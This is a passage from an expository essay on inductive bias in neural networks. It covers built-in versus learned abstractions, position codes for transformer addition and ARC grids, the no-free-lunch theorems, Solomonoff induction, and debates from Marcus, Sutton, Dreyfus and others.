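The training examples can't show that 1110 is wrong, because "copy the number" and "round down to an even number" fit all eight of them equally well. People prefer the first rule, but this network's wiring leads it to the second. A designer can lead the network to the first rule instead by making all four outputs share one bias and one weight from the matching input, with no other connections. The network then has two numbers to set instead of 20, and what it learns about the first three bits applies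 to the last. But it can no longer learn to round down, even from examples that include odd numbers.

Whether an example counts as new in this sense depends on how the input is coded. Berent and Marcus, in *No integration without structured representations*, imagine a network that learns to double syllables, turning "ba" into "baba" and "ta" into "tata". If each consonant has its own input, "pa" is as new as a syllable beginning with the last sound of "Bach". If the inputs stand for features, p has no new ones, because it is made with the lips like b and is unvoiced like t, but the sound in "Bach" still has features that were absent from the network's training. Berent and Marcus say that associative networks generalise to new combinations of familiar features but not to new features, whereas a rule that applies to "any syllable" covers both.

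They also describe tests on networks that turn commands into actions. When João Loula and colleagues trained a network on "jump left", "jump around left" and "walk right", but never on a command with "around right", it got 2.46 per cent of the "jump around right" tests correct.

### Changing the code, the wiring or the practice

Atticus Geiger and colleagues answered Marcus by changing how the objects were encoded. They gave each object a list of random numbers, so that every input was active in training, and trained fully connected networks to classify pairs of objects as the same or different. The networks could then do this for objects that were not in the training data. They needed fewer examples when the lists came from a network already trained on other tasks. But this classification is easier than Marcus's task, in which the network has to reproduce the new object.

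In 2021, Taylor Webb and colleagues designed a network that stored each picture in a memory and compared new pictures with the stored ones. The part that learned the rule received only the results of these comparisons, not the pictures themselves. After learning rules such as "the first and third are the same" from five of 100 characters, the network applied them almost perfectly to the other 95. The designers did not specify which rule to learn, but they built in the comparison that all the rules depend on. This is much like giving a tic-tac-toe network an input for each completed line.

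Transformers already compare their inputs, but with learned weights, which may not work for a symbol that never came up in training. Enric Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed this case in 2023. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers for two symbols, a transformer's score for the pair is essentially

xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where W is a table of learned weights. They replaced W with W + aI, where a is one extra learned number and I is the table that leaves a list unchanged. This adds a × (xᵢ · xⱼ) to the score. With random lists of length 1, the addition is a when the two symbols are the same and close to zero when they differ, even if both are new. They added a similar number to the part of the network that passes information on, to help it copy a new symbol into its answer.

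They proved that an ordinary transformer can learn to compare unseen symbols, given enough varied examples, while a fully connected network with one input per symbol cannot. But the ordinary transformer needed very many examples, and it got worse at copying new symbols as the lists representing them became longer. The two extra numbers for each attention head helped with both problems. Training can set these numbers to zero, so they don't force the network to treat symbols alike and are a much weaker built-in abstraction than Webb's.

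A network can also acquire the missing bias through training. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which word meanings kept changing, so it had to work out each new meaning from a few examples. Its error rate was below 1 per cent on commands like those earlier networks had failed on. As with the meta-learned weights of Bencomo and colleagues, people had chosen the training tasks to encourage this kind of generalisation.

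### The day of the week

Other researchers have claimed that some tasks are too hard for a network unless a person first divides them into steps. In 1989 Dennis Norris gave the example of working out the day of the week for a date, which some autistic people do with great accuracy. For dates from 1900 to 1999, the method is

weekday = remainder of (day + month code + year code) ÷ 7

where 0 is Sunday. The month code for October is 0. The year code is the last two digits plus a quarter of them, rounded down, so 1997 gives 97 + 24 = 121. For 24 October 1997 the total is 145, which leaves a remainder of 5, a Friday. In January and February of a leap year, the total has to be one lower.

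Gradient descent has almost nothing to start from in this task, because the day, month or year alone gives almost no information about the weekday, just as one input of exclusive-or gives none about the output. Norris's ordinary network learned its training dates but failed on new ones. Norris then divided the task into three steps and trained a separate network on each. The combined system got more than 90 per cent of new dates right, and nearly all its mistakes were in January and February of leap years. Norris concluded that the network had learned so well only because a person had helped.

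Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma, in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, challenged this in a paper for the 1999 NeurIPS proceedings. They used the same dates, from 1950 to 1999, and trained on one-fifth of them. The input was a one-hot code with 31 units for the day, 12 for the month and 50 for the year, feeding a single hidden layer. They compared three ways of training:

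- With plain backpropagation and 12 hidden units, the network got 28.8 per cent of new dates wrong, and 20.8 per cent of its training dates.
- With weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight slightly, and 25 hidden units, it did about as well as Norris's three-part system.
- With their own method, BP-SOM, and 25 hidden units, it did significantly better still.

BP-SOM adds a map of 144 typical patterns of hidden activity, each labelled with a weekday. During training, the program moves the hidden activity for each date closer to the most similar pattern with the correct label. Dates that fall on the same weekday therefore come to produce similar hidden activity.

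So Norris was wrong to say that the network needed a person to divide up the task. Weight decay was enough to match the divided system, and it contains no information about calendars. BP-SOM doesn't either, but it does build in a preference for a few distinct groups of hidden patterns, which suits a task with seven answers. The input code also helped. Each month and year had its own unit, so a single weight could store the number for that month or year, and a hidden unit could add up the three numbers in the formula. The network still had to compute the remainder and correct for leap years. The code also limited what the network could learn, since a date in 2000 would have needed a new input unit with untrained weights.

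Weijters and colleagues couldn't work out how the network calculated dates, but they could work out how it handled a second task, deciding whether the number of 1s among twelve bits is odd or even. They trained on 1,000 of the 4,096 possible strings, in ten runs that differed only in their random starting weights. BP-SOM got about 99 per cent of new strings right in nine of the runs and did no better than guessing in the tenth.

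In the network they examined, the weights from six inputs were all negative and those from the other six were all positive. The hidden layer was in effect subtracting the number of 1s in one group from the number in the other. If a and b are the numbers of 1s in the two groups, a − b is even exactly when a + b is, so the difference is enough to determine whether the total is even. A person would probably have told the network to count all the 1s, but it learned to use the difference as its intermediate step.

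### Four strings and two shapes

People can also carry a structure over to completely new materials, which is a harder test than new examples of the same task. Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, compared networks with people on a puzzle based on the Klein 4-group, a small structure from algebra. Four meaningless strings stand at the corners of a hidden square, and two shapes stand for horizontal and vertical moves:

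| | |
|---|---|
| PEJ | BIP |
| SIY | JAS |

People saw only a string and a shape, and had to predict the string that the move led to. There were eight such questions, and people learned the right answer after each one. Once they had mastered the puzzle, they got another with new strings and shapes.

By the fourth puzzle, twelve people made an average of two mistakes in their first pass through the eight questions. This is about as good as possible, because people can only guess the first two answers. Suppose those answers show that a triangle leads from PEJ to BIP and a circle from SIY to PEJ. They place three strings on the square, so JAS must take the fourth corner, and the other six answers follow. Someone who noticed only that no string leads to itself, and that no string appears twice with the same shape, would make 3.34 mistakes on average.

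Phillips and Halford gave a network one input for each string and shape, two small hidden layers and one output for each string. To imitate a new puzzle, they reset the weights from the inputs and the weights to the outputs, but kept those between the hidden layers. The network then failed to learn many of the answers in the second puzzle. They made the test much easier by resetting only the three weights from one string's input and training on seven of the eight questions. The network learned all seven in four of ten runs, but got the eighth wrong in each of those four.

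In *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans* (1998), Phillips worked out how many answers a network could predict at best with various abstractions built in:

| What is built in | Answers it could predict |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights kept from the last puzzle | 0 |
| Only four possible internal states | 4 |
| The same connections for reading and producing strings | 5 |
| Each string must have a corner of its own | 6 |
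| Access in every direction | 6, and also missing shapes and starting strings |

Only the last design matches people, who could also name the missing shape or starting string. These are theoretical limits, and Phillips didn't train the five designs to see whether they reached them.

Jamrozik and Shultz (2007), in *Learning the Structure of a Mathematical Group*, objected that the one-hot code had made transfer nearly impossible, because each string had its own weights. They represented each string by a different whole number from 5 to 16 and each move by a number from 1 to 4. Every puzzle now used the same few inputs, and the networks kept all their weights from one puzzle to the next. Twelve networks, which added hidden units as needed, learned four puzzles in turn and needed fewer training passes for the later ones. Practice on an unrelated task gave no such benefit, so the improvement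 didn't come simply from having more hidden units.

Phillips had already cautioned against coding each string as a single number, since a network may then generalise because of how the numbers happen to be arranged. The one-hot code was meant to rule that out, so the choice of code determines what the experiment tests. Only a grasp of the structure can help a network with one-hot inputs, but the network has no way to apply it to new inputs, as it could with number codes.

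Jamrozik and Shultz also changed the task, having networks judge whether a start, a move and a result belonged together. The networks trained on all 64 combinations in every puzzle. They learned faster, but nobody tested whether they could work out six answers from two. The experiment therefore shows that some learning carried over, but it doesn't establish that the networks did what people do.

### One addition, several codes

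Addition raises the same problem for transformers, since a program that has learned to add short numbers should be able to add longer ones. Take 5738 + 6594 = 12332:

| | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Ten thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | |
| Second number | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | |
| Carried in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the 1 in 12332 before it has written down any of the carries that lead to it. If it writes the answer backwards, as 23321, each step needs only two digits and the carry from the column before. In 2023 Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on both formats and found that the models learned the reversed one from far fewer examples. But the models still failed on numbers longer than those in training.

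The way numbers are split into tokens also affects how well language models add. Many models read up to three digits as a single token. Splitting from the left gives 573|8 + 659|4 = 123|32. The first chunk of each number then covers thousands to tens, while the first chunk of the answer covers ten thousands to hundreds. Splitting from the right gives 5|738 + 6|594 = 12|332, where the chunks line up. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse made GPT-3.5 use the second kind of split by putting commas in the numbers. Its accuracy on additions of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. They had not retrained the model, so it must already have had much of the ability, which the usual split had kept it from using.

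For longer sums, the network also has to find which digits belong together. With the numbers reversed, the sum is 8375 + 4956 = 23321, and the positions of the units digits are as follows:

| Code | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the whole text, 4-digit numbers | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Place in the whole text, 20-digit numbers | 1 | 22 | 43 |
| Place within each number, any length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

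A digit-position code always gives matching digits the same label, whereas with the ordinary code the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers. But a network trained on 20-digit numbers would have no trained label for the 21st digit. Sean McLeish and colleagues solved this in 2024 by starting the labels at a random point in each training example, so that the network also learned to use the higher ones. Trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, it got 92.9 per cent of much longer additions right. Running the same layers several times raised this to 99.1 per cent. In the same year, Hanseul Cho and colleagues also gave matching digits the same label, and extended addition from at most 30 digits in training to 200 in tests.

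These codes indicate which digits to add together, but not how to add or carry. They can also be less reliable than the best results suggest. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 40 digits and got them to add 100-digit numbers, but found that success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In 2025, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues represented each number by its position on several circles, one that goes round once every 10, another every 100, and so on for higher powers of ten. On the circle for 100, 5738 is 0.38 of the way round and 6594 is 0.94. Together they make 1.32 turns, which ends at 0.32, and the last two digits of the sum are 32. Adding the turns includes the carry from units to tens, so it needs no separate step. When adding six-digit decimals, networks with this code needed 64 times fewer examples to reach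 99 per cent accuracy than networks given digits or ordinary tokens.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three ordinary language models had learned something similar on their own. The models represented numbers on a helix, with circles for periods such as 10 and 100, and used the helix to add. Designers could supply abstractions like these circles or the "mine" and "yours" labels in the Othello network, but networks also learned them with enough training.

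More training can also replace a digit-position code. In another 2025 experiment, Lee and colleagues had a transformer answer slightly longer sums than it had trained on, trained it on those answers, and repeated the process. It progressed from 10-digit to 100-digit additions without a special position code. The digits of the answers were still reversed, and the researchers chose how quickly the sums grew.

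### Grids as lists and as grids

Position codes make a similar difference in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The grids can be up to 30 by 30.

A transformer usually receives a grid as one long list, row by row. The cell directly below another is three places later in the list if the grid is three cells wide, like a tic-tac-toe board, and ten places later if the grid is ten cells wide. A two-dimensional code labels each cell by its row and column, so "one down" is the same step in every grid.

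In 2024 Wenhao Li and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each of 400 ARC puzzles. Most attempts with a standard vision transformer failed, even with a million examples of a puzzle. They then gave each cell its own token, added two-dimensional positions, marked the edges of the grid, and labelled which cells belonged to the same object. The new version scored close to 100 per cent on more than half of the puzzles. The object labels are a much stronger abstraction than the positions, because another program had already divided the grid into objects. Because the models trained on a million examples of every puzzle, the experiment didn't test whether they could work out a new rule from a few pairs.

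Keya Hu and colleagues came closer to that test in 2025. They treated ARC as an image problem and trained a network with 18 million weights on ARC puzzles, then trained it further on the example pairs of each new puzzle. It solved 54.5 per cent of the new puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4 per cent, about as many as an average person. A version with one-dimensional positions and none of the other features borrowed from image recognition solved about half as many as the single network. The other features included placing each grid at different sizes and positions on a larger canvas, so the two-dimensional code accounts for only part of the gain.

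A network can also do fairly well without that code. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that a network with only 7 million weights, which read each grid as a list and repeatedly improved its answer, solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the original ARC test and 8 per cent in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Its training set included about a thousand altered copies of each example, with the grids rotated, reflected or shifted and the colours swapped. These copies provided much of the information about geometry that was missing from the position code.

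Large language models have since done much better. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where the standard test presents the grids as rows of digits. A model with enough training can evidently recover the two-dimensional layout from text. Gemini may also have learned the puzzles' conventions. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested an earlier version, the model's reasoning used the usual ARC colours for the digits, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

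## Can a learner be free of preconceptions?

With enough training, networks have learned abstractions that a designer could have supplied, such as "mine" and "yours" in Othello or the circles for adding numbers. That might suggest that a learner could start with no preconceptions at all. Minsky told Sussman that even a randomly wired machine has them, and a short argument supports this:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules disagree about new cases.
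2. A learner that generalises must favour some of these rules over others.
3. The examples can't supply that preference, so it comes from the learner's design or from earlier experience.
4. Therefore no learner that generalises is free of preconceptions.

### One set of examples, many rules

Boards A to D illustrated the first premise, since they fit both "x has three in a line" and "x holds the centre". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with numbers. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns every number unchanged, so that 0 gives 0. But the remainder of

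x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

after division by 19 fits too, because the product is zero for all three examples, and this function gives 9 for 0. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit the examples, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer for 0.

A common method is to choose from a small family of functions, but preferring one small family over another is already a preconception. The functions a₁x + a₀ form a family of 361 that includes the obvious guess. The functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form a family of the same size that includes the odd-looking alternative, so size gives no reason to prefer the first family.

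Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* considers a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples. It keeps all of them and lets them vote on each new case. For every rule that answers yes to a new board, another answers no to that board and gives the same answers everywhere else. The vote on a new board is therefore always tied, and the learner can only repeat the answers in its examples.

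### No free lunch on three boards

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result, one of the so-called no-free-lunch theorems. A small case shows how it works. Suppose that two learners have trained on boards A to D. One has settled on the line rule and the other on the centre rule, and they now face three new boards:

| Board | Squares with x | Squares with o | Line learner | Centre learner |
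|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | yes | no |
| F | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 3 | no | yes |
| G | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2 | yes | yes |

If the right answers could be anything, there are eight possibilities:

| Right answers for E, F, G | Line learner gets right | Centre learner gets right |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes (tic-tac-toe) | 3 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 |
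| no, yes, yes | 1 | 3 |
| no, yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 2 | 2 |
| no, no, no | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Any other learner also gets 12 out of 24, because on each board four of the eight possibilities are "yes" and four are "no".

The theorem also covers methods of choosing between learners. In cross-validation, an experimenter holds back some examples, trains several learners on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the examples held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), each method beats the other on some target rules, and their average performance over all target rules is the same.

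### What the theorem assumes

The average treats all target rules as equally likely, counts only new cases, and scores each answer as right or wrong. With other scoring methods, some learners do have an advantage, as Wolpert noted in a working paper. For example, suppose yes is 1, no is 0, and answers are scored by their squared error. If yes and no are equally likely, a learner that always answers ½ has an error of ¼, while one that answers only 0 or 1 has an average error of ½.

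The assumption of equal likelihood has drawn the most criticism. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If so, we should expect all learners to perform equally well.

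Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing learners and doesn't claim that all rules are equally likely in the real world. Knowing only that some rules are likelier than others isn't enough to choose a learner, because the likelier rules might suit a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert still has to justify assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all.

They defend a weaker claim that needs no such probabilities and is enough for the second premise. Any learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the table, when the right answers are no, yes and no, the line learner gets every board wrong and a learner with the opposite preferences gets them all right.

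Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that many standard methods don't have to work in every possible world. Such a method takes as input both the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that someone has chosen for the task. Mathematicians can show that the method does about as well as those rules allow. By analogy, a network's designer chooses the input code and wiring for each task, while backpropagation stays the same.

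### Where the first preference comes from

Earlier experience can give a learner a preference, as it did with the meta-learned starting weights of Bencomo and colleagues. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner's first preference can't come from experience. Past tasks are themselves examples, and any record of them is consistent with every possible next task. A learner that draws on past tasks must already prefer some continuations of that record to others.

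Evolution needs preconceptions too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day a number comes up, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. If simple functions were more common at the start, a larger share survives. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started with a similar bias toward simplicity, because molecules form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

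A learner can also revise its preferences. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, observed that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to express the concept it needs to learn. They proposed a way for such a program to extend its language automatically. But the program still needs a preference among possible extensions.

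### A preference for short programs

A learner's preconceptions need not be about the task, and people need not supply them. The clearest example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence by combining the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Shorter programs therefore count for more, whatever the task.

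To measure its performance, charge a predictor −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave the probability p. A prediction of ½ then costs one bit. Because the mixture includes every program, its total cost exceeds that of a program with weight w by at most

log₂(1/w)

which is L bits for a program of length L. Over a million predictions, the method loses at most 100 bits to the best 100-bit program, or 0.0001 bits per prediction. It needs no knowledge of what the sequence is about.

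The guarantee is much less useful with few examples. Guessing the winner on all 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards loses 958 bits. If the line rule took 1,000 bits to write as a program, a guarantee of losing at most 1,000 bits more than the rule does would be worthless here. If the computer already had a command for completed lines and the rule took ten bits, the guarantee would be very strong. A designer who supplies line detectors similarly makes the right rule short.

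Program length also depends on the programming language, so almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has access to. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out the full method, but they cite evidence that some networks have a similar preference. Consistent with this, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions. It is still an open question whether practical training favours short programs in general.

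### The human sense of a reasonable answer

A preference for simplicity may not match what people find reasonable. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus raised this problem in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They explain that a network should treat new cases of the same type alike, but someone has to decide what counts as the same type. When the network gives an unexpected answer, one could say that it has failed to generalise, or that it has been using a different definition all along. A designer can wire the network to rule out unwanted definitions, but it then has only the intelligence that the designer built in for that context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to others.

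Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what counts as a reasonable generalisation. To learn humanlike associations from its own experience, it would also have to share our needs and emotions and have a humanlike body.

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) illustrates the problem with a story it calls a legend. The army trains an early network to recognise tanks among trees. The network also does well on pictures held back from training, but then fails completely on a new set. Someone notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Whether or not this happened, networks and other learners do make such mistakes. The decision tree that called a drawn tic-tac-toe board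 a win for x had also found a shortcut that worked on its training data.

They were right that examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type, but their claim that a network needs a human body has held up less well. Gemini 3 Deep Think has no human body, and its architecture isn't a copy of the brain, yet it solved most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to find the continuation that people consider right. But it learned from vast amounts of human writing, so it may have picked up the human sense of a reasonable answer from its examples. That would fit another condition on their 1992 list, that a network must share our socialisation.

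### Arguments for building more in

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat gave a statistical reason for built-in structure in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Imagine training the same kind of network on many different sets of examples and asking each copy about one new case. If the right answer has no random part, then

average squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + variance of the answers

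The first term is the squared bias, where "bias" has a narrower meaning than in "inductive bias". The formula shows why always answering ½ is better than guessing 0 or 1 at random. Both learners have a squared bias of ¼, but guessing adds a variance of ¼.

Geman and colleagues argued that a flexible network has little bias but high variance, and that reducing the variance on hard problems takes too many examples. They concluded that designers should build in the important properties. But in 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that once a network is big enough to fit all its training examples, making it even bigger can reduce its errors on new ones. The formula still holds, so something about these networks or their training must favour solutions that generalise, though this need not be knowledge of the task.

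In *Trading Spaces* (1997), Andy Clark and Chris Thornton were concerned with tasks whose pattern is invisible until the learner recodes the input. One of their examples has just six cases:

| First number | Second number | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

The first number alone doesn't help predict the answer, because each of its values appears once with a yes and once with a no. The second gives only a weak clue. But the answer is yes exactly when the difference between the two numbers is 1, so a learner that receives the difference has almost nothing left to learn. Clark and Thornton argued that there are far too many possible recodings for a learner to search blindly, and that successful learners reuse recodings from earlier learning or from their culture.

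Weijters and colleagues' odd-or-even network learned a useful recoding without such help, but it had only twelve inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's results suggest that the search becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. So Clark and Thornton were right about the difficulty of the search, although a network can manage it on small tasks.

Gary Marcus argued for more built-in structure in a 2018 essay, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that AlphaZero hadn't started from a blank slate, since its programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the convolutions. He proposed building in more, such as representations of objects, places and causes, and operations that apply to any value of a variable. The network that failed to copy odd numbers lacked the last of these. In 2019 DeepMind weakened part of the argument with MuZero, which matched AlphaZero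 without using the rules to look ahead. MuZero learned to predict what it needed for the search, but the search was still built in.

### Timing, architecture and computation

Jeffrey Elman and colleagues took a middle position in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). They distinguished three ways something can be inborn. A brain could start with knowledge in the strengths of particular connections, it could have an architecture that suits some tasks, or its development could follow a timetable. They thought the first was rare in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that architecture and timing explained more.

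In 1993, Elman tested the effect of timing with a network that predicted the next word in a sentence. The network failed on sentences with embedded clauses, but succeeded if it trained on simple sentences first or if its memory started short and grew longer. Neither method builds any grammar into the network. But in 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that a similar network could learn these sentences from the start.

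Matthew Rispoli, reviewing the book in 1999, objected that knowledge was hidden in the researchers' choice of examples. In one of Elman's simulations, a network learned to separate nouns from verbs, but no word in the training sentences served as both, as "smell" and many other English words do. Simulations of the past tense likewise paired each verb's basic form with its past form, so someone had already set aside forms such as "walks" and "walking". Rispoli's objection is a fair criticism of what the simulations showed about children, but it doesn't show whether a network would fail on less selective examples.

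Some philosophers have gone further than Marcus and argued that a learner must start with concepts. Jerry Fodor held that people acquire concepts by testing hypotheses, and that they can't test a hypothesis without the concepts to state it. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses neural networks to show how a learner might develop representations without testing hypotheses. NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to turn English text into speech sounds. Before training, its hidden units didn't group letters in any useful way, but afterwards their activity formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants. The code for the target sounds may well have encouraged this grouping, but training produced it in the hidden layer by adjusting weights, without any stated hypothesis about vowels. If Shea is right, a learner can have an inductive bias without any concepts.

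In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, especially search and learning, overtake these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Ebtekar and colleagues quote his conclusion that building "how we think we think" into programs fails in the end.

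Sutton's essay accepts some inductive bias. It approves of vision networks that use only convolution and a few invariances, though Ebtekar and colleagues note that methods with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced these networks. Marcus and Sutton could therefore agree about what was built into AlphaZero and still disagree about whether future programs need more built-in structure.

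The experiments with games and grids give each side some support. KataGo needed more training without its Go-specific features, but more computing can make up for that. In contrast, changing how a chess transformer encodes the squares improved it more than doubling its size did. The network still had to learn how the squares were related, so the new encoding is closer to the structure that Sutton accepts than to a list of chess concepts.

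### Papert's question about tasks

In *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert (1988) recalls that a network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or (the 558 sweeps through four patterns). Papert thought people should ask why this task took so long and which tasks the same network would learn faster, instead of arguing about whether to be impressed that it learned at all or critical of how slow it was. Minsky and Papert had taken this approach in *Perceptrons*. For example, a small network without hidden units can easily tell triangles from squares, but deciding whether a drawing is all in one piece takes a very large one.

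Papert also noted that exclusive-or combines two easy tasks, answering yes only to one-zero and answering yes only to zero-one. Each is easier to learn alone. With +1 for "on" and −1 for "off", the work of Abbe and Boix-Adserà suggests why:

| Task | Function |
|---|---|
| Yes only when a is on and b is off | (1 + a − b − ab)/4 |
| Yes only when b is on and a is off | (1 − a + b − ab)/4 |
| Exclusive-or, the sum of the two | (1 − ab)/2 |

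The first two tasks have terms in a alone and b alone, which gradient descent can start learning from. Combining the tasks cancels these terms and leaves only the product ab.

Papert was wrong to expect networks to scale badly in general, but his question about scaling was a good one, and results like these have begun to answer it. They also make the dispute over built-in abstractions more precise, because a designer can ask which missing term makes a task hard and then decide whether to supply it.

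### Same answers, different insides

A network with built-in abstractions and a network without them might give the same answers but reach them in different ways. For example, the hidden unit in the hand-built network for exclusive-or detects "both on", while the one in the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained learned to detect "neither on". Both networks answer all four possible inputs correctly, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

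Disconnecting the hidden unit can. The hand-built network then wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. The trained network still gets that case right, but it wrongly turns on when neither is on. (Its output is on with one input and off with two, so each input must push it down. With no input on and no hidden unit to hold it off, it comes on.)

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made a similar comparison with larger networks. They took the first from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a page of 15. Each image was drawn by a network that used a pixel's position and distance from the centre to produce the pixel's colour. Over many generations, users had bred a network that drew a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the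 same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull.

The two pictures looked the same, and each showed its network's output for every possible input, since every input is a pixel. The researchers then drew the activity of each hidden unit as an image. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appeared in early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, the patterns were disorganised, and the two sides didn't seem to match until the output layer.

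Changing a single weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or close one eye while leaving a recognisable skull, but in the trained network it distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several separate places, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

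The architecture can't explain the difference, because both networks had the same one. It included units with a bell-shaped response, which treat left and right alike and make symmetry easy to represent. But the bred network came from a long series of human choices, and people may have favoured images that changed in orderly ways. The comparison therefore doesn't show which part of the breeding process mattered.

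Another objection is that the trained network might represent symmetry in combinations of units, which looking at units one by one would miss. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the main combinations of activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained.

It is less clear whether large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it didn't have one general method of adding. But its answers differed, so the example doesn't show that two models with the same answers can have different abstractions. GPT-3 is also from 2020, and they acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models, though they argue that the underlying fractures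 could still be there.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues reached a more optimistic view in 2024, finding that as models improve, different networks become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. Both findings could be true, since two networks might group inputs the same way and still respond differently to a change in their weights.

To test whether the difference matters in practice, an experimenter could train both skull networks further on only the left half of a new skull with a wider mouth, then look at the right half each network produces. If the bred network uses the same weights for both sides, its right half should change to match.
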